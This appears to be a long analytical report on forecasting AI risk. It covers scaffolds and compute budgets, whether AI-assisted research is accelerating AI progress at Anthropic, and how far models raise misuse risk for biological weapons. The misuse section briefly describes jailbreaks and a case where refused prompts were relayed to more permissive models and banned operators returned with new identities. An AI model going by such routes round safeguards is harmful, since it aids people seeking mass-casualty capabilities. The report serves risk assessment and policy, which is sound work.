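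The model in these teams, Qwen3.8-27B, is small and open-weight, so its developer can't recall it. At equal cost, its teams beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, on four of the eight tasks where a comparison was possible. So even a model well short of the frontier can sometimes reach frontier results if someone pays for enough copies and can score the results automatically.

Other studies find that teams of agents do no better than a single agent given the same resources. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared the two with the same number of model calls, and the team's 1.5-point lead was well within the noise. *PACE* (2026) attributes such disagreements to differences in the tasks and in how researchers equalise computing. In one question-answering study that it reviews, agents that debated each other beat a single agent only when the thinking budget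 was so small that their reasoning was cut short. With at least ten times that budget, the single agent did better.

Coordination also adds overhead, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured at between 58% and 515%, depending on how the team was organised. Wang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence about danger because their tasks, like much hacking, allow many tries and reward only the best. The group of hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face was larger than any in these experiments.

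### What a gap is worth in months

Dividing the score gap between two scaffolds by the monthly improvement in new models expresses the gap as months of model progress. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems in the weakest scaffold and 38.8% in the strongest, a gap of 15.6 points. With the scaffold held fixed, scores rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, or about 2.7 points a month. GPT-4o's gain from the better scaffold therefore equaled about six months of model progress. For the Claude Opus 4 generation, the gap between scaffolds was 4.4 points, or less than two months of progress, and some of that gap came from comparing slightly different models.

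The same calculation works for budgets. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent frontier model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks. With 50 million it had one of about four hours, six times as long. Six times is 2.6 doublings. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the cyber horizon at the smaller budget had doubled every 4.7 months, so:

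2.6 × 4.7 ≈ 12 months

An evaluator who always used the small budget would see this ability about a year late. The delay would be shorter if progress has sped up, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend by a wide margin. AISI also estimates that the larger budget lengthens frontier models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, but this estimate is less certain because the longest task in its set takes 12 hours.

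| Same model, two set-ups | Gap | Months of model progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, weakest and strongest scaffold | 15.6 points | About 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 generation, range of scaffolds | 4.4 points | Under 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ReAct and Claude Code | None that METR could measure | About 0 |
| Recent frontier model, 2.5 and 50 million tokens on cyber tasks | 40 minutes to 4 hours | About 12 |

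*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed improvements made after training, such as tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. Most raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Models in 2023 needed much more help than today's, so those multipliers are a poor guide to what a new scaffold would add now.

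### Whether model releases are enough to go on

Some people think scaffolds multiply the danger from any given model. If so, forecasts based only on model releases are too low, and the error grows while a model is in use. Pausing the training of new models also wouldn't stop capabilities from rising, because people could keep building better scaffolds for existing ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly says that the frontier moves with tools, permissions and operating environments as well as with models.

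Others think that better models make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, because the models learn to plan, keep track of their work and check it on their own. Forecasting from model releases would then work quite well. The evidence from programming fits this view better. Besides METR's result and their own, Liu and Han cite a test of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. With the model held fixed, the releases brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use.

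Misuse is easier if a strong model needs only a simple loop to perform a dangerous task, because anyone who can get the model then has most of the ability on the day it comes out. If the task requires an elaborate scaffold, an attacker also needs the skill to build one.

Better models seem to need less help from scaffolding but gain more from extra computing. AISI found that, among models from the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A forecaster who relies on tests with small token budgets will therefore underestimate both current abilities and how fast they are growing. Testing each release with a large budget would fix much of this, but it would miss abilities that only become affordable later.

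The allowance can decide whether a model counts as having crossed a threshold. Suppose a small-budget test suggests that a model is eight months of progress short of a cyber threshold. A 12-month allowance puts it past the threshold for anyone willing to spend more than the test did. In the sum over capability levels, this moves probability from a lower level to a higher one without any new release. For medical advice, based on the evidence from HealthBench, the allowance would be close to zero.

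## Whether AI-assisted research will keep speeding up AI progress

Better scaffolds and larger budgets get more out of an existing model. AI can also speed up the development of the next model by doing part of the research, and that better model can then do more of the research for its successor. If this feedback loop is strong, it raises estimates of catastrophic risk because it makes the most dangerous capability levels more likely to arrive within a few years and leaves people less time at each level to prepare for the next.

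Hardly anyone denies that AI helps build better AI, so the dispute is about how strong this feedback is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI is heading for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical discussion. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) explain in a short METR note with the same title that some people use the term whenever models help build better models, some use it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and some use it only for research that AI does entirely on its own.

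### How strong the loop has to be

AI improves partly because developers use more computing power and partly because they find better methods. Software efficiency measures the gains from better methods. It doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year.

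If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, each improvement in software lets the same chips do more research, which speeds up progress. But the easy discoveries come first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last, which slows progress down. Which effect is stronger depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, a number usually written r.

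To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Meanwhile the chips are doing research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress soon becomes very slow. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

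| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | About 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | Over 500 years |

If r is 2, even an endless series of doublings would take less than 21 months, so the formula gives infinite efficiency within that time. Some physical limit would stop the growth first, but this kind of acceleration is what people mean by an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. They would do so only if r is above 1, which full automation alone doesn't guarantee.

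AI doesn't do all the research yet, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × a × c > 1

Here c is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when software efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. The value used for c is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points. The other new term, a, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point. If r is 1, a has to be above 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

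Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that a has been around 9% since coding agents came out. At that rate, doubling software efficiency makes research about one and a half times as productive, and the product of the three terms is about 0.6. Each doubling would have to make research twice as productive for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, so by this estimate it was not doing so in September, the paper's date. But they also see ample evidence that a is rising and don't rule out AI progress reaching that point soon.

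If the loop has a strength of 0.6, each unit of progress from people and chips leads to another 0.6 of a unit, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. If everything else kept growing at its usual rate, software progress would speed up until it was 2.5 times as fast as without AI's help, then level off. So a forecaster can expect much faster progress without expecting an explosion.

### What researchers know about r

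Researchers can't observe r directly, but they can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, provided both have been fairly steady. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 study of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). They assume that effort also triples, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold. These figures give an r of 1, which is exactly on the dividing line.

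Other estimates in their sources would give different answers. One, which covers the whole training process, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If effort tripled each year, r would then be about 2.1 and the threshold for a would fall to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. Another study estimates that pretraining efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, which would make r about 0.8 and the threshold 18%. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because nobody outside the companies knows how much the companies spend on each input. If effort grew ninefold a year, r would be back near 1 even with the tenfold estimate.

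The evidence therefore can't show which side of the line AI is on. A past average may also be a poor guide to the future, because r and the strength of the loop can fall as research runs short of an input. The main worry is computing power for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of its models, and nearly all the rest for experiments. A thousand brilliant AI researchers may not get much more done than a hundred if they have to share the same chips. An attempt to measure how far extra labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive. Good data and human judgement about which experiments to run could also become scarce.

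AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others, which can make progress speed up and then slow down. Suppose a training run has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's computing power to a hundredth nearly halves the total for the run, and further improvements to the step save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where someone can easily check whether a change worked, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

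AI might become very good at the optimisation problems that speed up AI research without improving as much at work that is hard to check. AI research could then keep accelerating, since that requires only research skills, with little effect on the wider economy. This is only partly reassuring about catastrophic risk, because success at hacking is also easy to check, so AI might become very good at that too.

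### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to base these estimates mostly on published scores and company announcements. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and on 5 November they published the closest look anyone outside an AI company has had at the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, records of software efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. According to The Indian Express, three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

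METR initially thought a large speed-up would be surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German reprint of the METR study, explains that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so a big acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Most METR staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the data, though they still disagree among themselves.

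| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| How fast have Anthropic's scores risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How much faster is progress now? | About twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising |
| How much of today's speed-up is due to AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80% |
| Did faster growth in training compute cause it? | No, with confidence |
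| How productive do staff say AI makes them? | About 12 times as productive with the best internal model |
| Will a bottleneck stop it within 12 months? | No sign of a significant one, with low confidence |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to the scores. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 also allows for the chance that the scores are misleading. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which favours tasks that a computer can check. METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

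METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the first months of the speed-up, which makes it harder to credit AI with all of it. For AI to account for most of the speed-up by October 2026, its contribution must have grown while the other causes faded or became less important. That is quite possible, since the models improved a lot over the year, but the public version contains little evidence that readers could use to check it.

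The staff's figure of 12 is very weak evidence. It comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR calls such reports hard to interpret. In METR's own trial in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Part of that mistake came from inexperience with the tools, which is less of a problem for Anthropic's staff. But staff who say "12 times" may be thinking of tasks they would never have attempted by hand. The increase over time is slightly stronger evidence than the figure itself. The average was about half as high a few months earlier, when staff were using the older Mythos 5.

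Of METR's findings, the one about bottlenecks is the most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue, but it is also the one METR is least sure of. METR's staff looked for limits in algorithmic progress, training compute, computing power for experiments, and data, and found none that would take effect within a year. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of various bottlenecks from the public version, so other researchers can't look for what METR might have missed.

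Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages, but METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. METR concedes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The report is strong evidence that careful people with good access came to believe in a roughly twofold speed-up. It is weaker evidence about what caused the speed-up, and its only evidence about what comes next is that no obstacle is visible.

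### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

In June, Anthropic announced that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what that could mean for research as a whole. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them with nothing else. In a standard economic model, productivity uplift is then the square root of the increase in code:

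√8 ≈ 2.8

The productivity uplift depends mostly on how much code researchers produce, and little on whether coding can replace other research work. For an eightfold rise in code output, the uplift is 2.75 if coding can't replace other work and 3.1 if it can replace nearly all of it. In the first case, researchers would use the time they save for other things, so AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast to reach that output. In the second, they would code almost all day, and AI would have to make them only about four times as fast.

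The quality of the code is a bigger problem, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. The estimate from METR's 2025 trial is 1.8 times as many, though this figure is very uncertain. If it is right, and AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, the uplift falls to about two. Researchers also now build tools they would not have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a program that draws a diagram of every task in a project. Some people may also be coding more because AI has made it fun. After allowing for these effects, Kwa still estimates an uplift of about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree.

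Even that wouldn't make research 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs chips. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = (productivity uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a productivity uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5. Doubling the speed of a company's overall progress may take an even larger uplift. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, better software and more training compute contribute equally. If training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, which by the same rule takes an uplift of about seven.

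On this accounting, the staff's figure of 12 isn't absurd. It would make research nearly four times as fast and overall progress about 2.5 times as fast, which is above METR's central estimate but within its range. So the two numbers in METR's study are compatible, and the smaller one is what matters for risk.

Kwa doesn't find the gap between code and research very reassuring. Computing power at the companies is tripling every year, which by the same rule adds about 60% a year to research input, regardless of how much AI contributes. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while the uplift reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast. AI would account for only a factor of two in that speedup, so a company could be progressing very quickly before it reached Anthropic's capability threshold for automated research.

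### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

The AI Futures Project built a model that simulates this feedback loop. In the model, researchers get experiments done faster as AI takes over coding. AI also improves at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Both changes speed up software progress, which in turn makes AI better at coding and research taste. The group has changed its mind about the best starting point for the model.

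| Date of forecast | Main basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Time horizons | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is late 2029 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Time horizons, updated | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Productivity uplift minus 1 | Kokotajlo gives 50% to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029; Lifland's median is about 2030 |
| November 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic | All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

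A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder, so the shift is larger than the difference between the dates. The group subtracts 1 from productivity uplift because an uplift of 1 means AI adds nothing. If uplift rises from 1.2 to 1.4, people are only 17% more productive than before, but AI's contribution has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. Extrapolating the contribution gives a much steeper curve, which fits the idea that AI's help is growing exponentially from almost nothing.

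In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. Lifland and colleagues now read METR's study as showing a speedup of that size. The pace was 1.9 times the old one, and they attribute 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to AI. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If training compute supplies half of normal progress, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as it used to.

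They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported productivity uplift | Mid 2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
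| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rest on data from one company over about a year, and two depend on self-reports. The earliest date is the least reliable. To get it, the group threw out every run of its model that didn't reach 1.7 by November, which even in Kokotajlo's version meant over 96% of them. In the remaining runs, the loop happened to be very strong, so they predict a fast takeoff. If most runs fell short because the model's structure is flawed, the remaining runs are the wrong ones to trust. The group's preliminary attempts to explain the shortfall reached no firm conclusion. When the group also required runs to match an earlier estimate of 1.2 for May, the dates moved later.

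The simplest extrapolation is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the feedback loop from AI-assisted research getting stronger. If Anthropic only keeps its present pace, its models will probably have the research taste of a superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027. This assumes that taste keeps improving in step with benchmark scores. Anthropic wrote in June that large gaps remained in its models' ability to choose research goals.

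Forecasts from this kind of model also vary a lot with small choices. In February, METR published a version by Kwa, based on the AI Futures model but with only eight parameters, in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Kwa might well get an earlier date today, since that version predates the Anthropic study. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Forecasters on all sides had guessed too low, which is a reason both to take the new estimate seriously and to distrust anyone's model of what follows.

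### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam agrees that AI progress is fast and expects it to stay fast, but he argues that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength as Cunningham and colleagues do, the loop's strength is 0.1 to 0.2, far below their 0.6. The series that gave 2.5 would then add up to between 1.1 and 1.25. AI would make software progress at most a quarter faster, and the companies would still depend on more chips and people for nearly all their gains.

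METR's study is evidence against Naam's prediction. If AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, the feedback loop must be stronger than he thinks or must have strengthened recently. He has a good reply, though, because the speed-up is on well-specified tasks, and he argues that the gap between such tasks and real work is growing. If better scores don't make AI much better at actual research, each new model speeds up research less than the index suggests. OpenAI's records are mixed on this. Agents there improved quickly at research tasks by the 50% standard but barely at all by the 80% standard.

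The commentators David Holtz and Séb Krier accept that the pace has picked up but attribute it to rising spending on computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, but spending on computing power for experiments or for running agents could still be. Spending on running agents can grow quickly, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows.

Suppose AI did cause most of the speed-up, because Anthropic runs enormous numbers of agents on an enormous number of chips. METR would be right about the cause, but the speed-up would depend on spending that grows every month, and progress might stop accelerating once that spending stopped growing. METR's 80% figure is an estimate of how much AI contributes, so it can't show whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, which an intelligence explosion inside one company would require.

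AI companies don't have a fixed supply of chips, and better models bring in money to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second loop, which runs from capability to revenue to chips and back to capability. It is slower than the software loop because data centres take time to build. But the effects of the two loops add up, so together they could be self-sustaining even if the software loop is too weak on its own. Anyone who argues that a shortage of chips will slow progress also has to explain why METR saw no sign of one for the coming year. Cunningham and colleagues do list shortages of power and capital, and regulation, as reasons for doubt.

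In a third group of explanations, the speed-up is a jump that companies can't repeat. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic's Mythos might just be a much larger model. It cost about five times as much to use, so it may have brought forward gains that would otherwise have come later. He considered this one of the two most plausible explanations and doubted that a research loop was at work. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a steeper trend. That is consistent with a similar explanation, in which the change came from a new training method that happened to arrive at the right time.

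The best evidence against a single jump comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. If there had been only a single jump, the estimate should have fallen. By November, Todd was himself extrapolating Anthropic's data to a point where Claude leads the company's internal research by mid 2027. A lasting change in training methods is harder to rule out. It could steepen the trend for years without a feedback loop, and it may be among the causes that METR says mattered in late 2025.

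AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic by more than Naam's figure, but nobody has shown that the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Christiano's two-thirds chance of a sustained acceleration seems somewhat high on the public evidence, since r would have to stay above 1 as research moves into work that is harder to check. But 10% would be hard to defend when published estimates of r range from 0.8 to 2.

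### The data that would settle it

Another year of benchmark scores would give only limited evidence about whether AI-assisted research will keep speeding up AI progress. If Anthropic's pace of progress rises from two to three times the old rate during 2027, the cause could be either a strong feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, or a sharp rise in spending. Telling these apart requires data on how much Anthropic spent.

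Cunningham and colleagues list figures they would like companies to publish, and which companies could publish without revealing much. They want the growth rate of software efficiency inside the companies, which outsiders have had trouble estimating since 2024, when the companies stopped revealing how much computing power they use to train models. They also want a breakdown of research spending into people, data, experiments and running AI agents. No public data exist on spending on agents, though the strength of the feedback loop depends on it. Finally, they want direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI made.

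Experiments could show how much a shortage of chips would slow AI progress. A company could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power and compare how far they got. A less expensive proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If doubling researchers alone would barely help, adding many automated researchers wouldn't help much either.

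Experiments that compare people who use AI with people who don't are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) found in its second trial of AI coding tools that many developers now refuse to work without AI.

Some evidence can be gathered without the companies' cooperation. METR has looked for a faster rate of discovery in public records of security flaws, mathematical results and new algorithms. It has also sorted the improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, into those made by humans and those made by AI agents. Anyone can check these records, but a small model that runs on a few chips shows little about research that needs thousands. Comparing companies would also help. Google reports no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, even though its staff have strong models of their own. If Google's pace also doubles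 once AI does as much of its research as it does at Anthropic, that would support METR's view of what caused Anthropic's speed-up. If it doesn't, the speed-up may have had more to do with factors specific to Anthropic.

Anthropic already has most of these numbers. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said in November that the company's coming report would include its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing. In that report, growth in software efficiency over the past year and growth in research effort over the same period would be more useful than another benchmark. Dividing the first by the second gives r.

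## How far more capable models would help people cause mass harm

Faster AI research is dangerous partly because more capable models could help people who want to cause mass harm but don't know how. Misuse uplift is how much more such people can do with AI than with a search engine and other ordinary tools.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

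U = performance with AI / performance without AI

If 4% of people succeed at a task without AI and 20% succeed with it, U is 5. If nobody can do it without AI and some people can with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that a model needs the closest scrutiny. U alone doesn't give the risk, because a rise from one success in a million to five in a million also makes it 5. To estimate the probability of disaster, a forecaster also needs to know how many people would try and what would stop them.

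### From a skill to a yearly risk

Forecasters usually follow the would-be attackers through a chain of steps. A simple version looks like this:

R = T × [s + (1 − s) × a × (1 − g)] × q × (1 − d)

R is the expected number of successful attacks a year. When R is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one successful attack that year. T is the number of people who try each year, and s is the share of them who already have the hardest skill. AI could supply that skill to a share a of the rest, but safeguards on the AI block a fraction g of this help. Other defences, such as police work, stop a share d of attempts by people with the skill, and each remaining attempt succeeds with probability q.

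Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people try to cause mass harm each year and 10 of them have the necessary skill. Suppose also that AI could give that skill to 20% of the other 90, and that a skilled person's attempt succeeds one time in 1,000.

| Situation | People with the skill | Yearly chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 10 | 1% |
| AI helps, with no safeguards | 28 | 2.8% |
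| Safeguards on the AI block three-quarters of its help | 14.5 | 1.45% |
| Other defences also stop half of all attempts | 14.5 | 0.7% |

Perfect safeguards on the AI would only return the risk to its original 1%, because 10 people could cause mass harm without its help. Defences outside the AI work against everyone, including those 10, so they can reduce the risk below 1%.

The same AI adds much less risk when the skill is already common. If 50 of the 100 people already had the skill, AI would raise the number to 60, and the risk would grow by a fifth instead of almost tripling. AI could also change T, since more people may try something that looks achievable.

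Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a fuller model of this kind for an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. He divided potential attackers into biologists with laboratory PhDs, people with science degrees, and everyone else. For each group he estimated how many people there are, how many could do the laboratory work, how many the authorities would catch, and how many would try. He based his estimates on past cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

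He then supposed that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates do the laboratory work and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

In Righetti's scenario, the number of people able to carry out such an attack grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the people AI adds come from groups he thinks are less likely to try than trained biologists. He estimates that in each group, fewer than one in a million people would try in a given year. Hardly any data exist on this, which partly explains why his 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

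What little is known about T suggests that some groups would try. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, and reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants using several chatbots, including to design explosive devices. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had cut off users whose work could have supported biological weapons. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026), at least two of them had links to military or state institutions. Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the cases don't prove that anyone intended harm. These users were trained scientists, whereas most studies of misuse uplift look at novices.

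### What experts expected from better models

The largest survey on this question came from the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

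Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that most experts expected AI to reach, between 2030 and 2040, the abilities the survey asked about. But OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists by April 2025, and AI had probably met a second of the study's conditions. If the experts' answers are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should have been 1.5% by the time the study came out.

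In a second survey, begun after August 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts for the chance of a similar event in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The participants weren't the same, and some may not have known about the test result. Another likely explanation for the unchanged median is that someone who expects a milestone in the 2030s probably imagines that AI will also be much better at everything else by then. When a model passes the test years early, those other improvements haven't happened yet, so the 1.5% may have been an estimate of the risk in a world with more capable AI overall.

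The 2025 study also asked about something closer to real harm. Participants supposed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a living virus in the laboratory. With 50%, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.25% a year. The study then added two safeguards:

- AI companies keep the weights of their best models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
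- The law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

Together, the two safeguards lowered the estimate to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. They also brought the risk nearly back to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

Neither safeguard is fully in place. The US has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, but experts gave them only tempered praise, according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The first safeguard looks harder to achieve, because open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Users can also get around restrictions on closed models. In one of Anthropic's cases, when Claude refused prompts, an intermediary service sent them to more permissive models, and after Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access with new identities. RAND, a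 research organisation, warns that no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

Over the 24 years from 2027 to the end of 2050, a yearly risk of 0.3% gives about a 7% chance of at least one such epidemic, and a yearly risk of 1.5% gives about 30%. Part of the baseline is unrelated to AI or terrorism, because the institute counted laboratory accidents as human-caused.

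### What happened when novices tried

Surveys record what experts believe about AI's help. Controlled trials measure it by giving some people AI and others only the internet.

| Trial | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, with models from summer 2023 | Planned a biological attack as part of a team | No significant difference |
| Active Site, summer 2025 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
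| Scale AI and SecureBio, published February 2026 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Amazon, published July 2026 | Planned attacks with four types of weapon | Confirmed uplift for one type |

The most realistic of these is the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a fully equipped lab for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for more dangerous work, without being told which methods or materials to use. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual biological safeguards.

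Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Since so few finished, the researchers pooled the results from every task and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These results are some evidence of a modest benefit from the models of that summer, and fairly strong evidence against a large one. Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

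AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests where the researchers had expert scores. The AI alone often did better than the novices using it, so the novices weren't getting the most out of it.

For planning, the evidence is mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial Amazon ran on a model before releasing it. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most types, the participants had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. Some planned with AI, some planned without it, and some planned without it and then used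 AI to improve their plan the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them, and confirmed that AI made a material difference only for radiological weapons. Amazon has an interest in finding that its own model gives little help, but the team set its criteria in advance.

Estimates of misuse uplift also depend on what a model is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model with a rival, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. The trial was small, involved only planning and found nothing statistically significant. Even a clear result would show only how much the new model adds to what people can already get from other AI. If every developer compares its model with the last release, misuse uplift can grow a little each time without any of them reporting a large increase.

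#### Whether test scores carry over to physical work

The gap between the laboratory and computer results supports the common objection that people need hands-on skill no chatbot can give them. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, emphasises how far the tests are from estimating real-world risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

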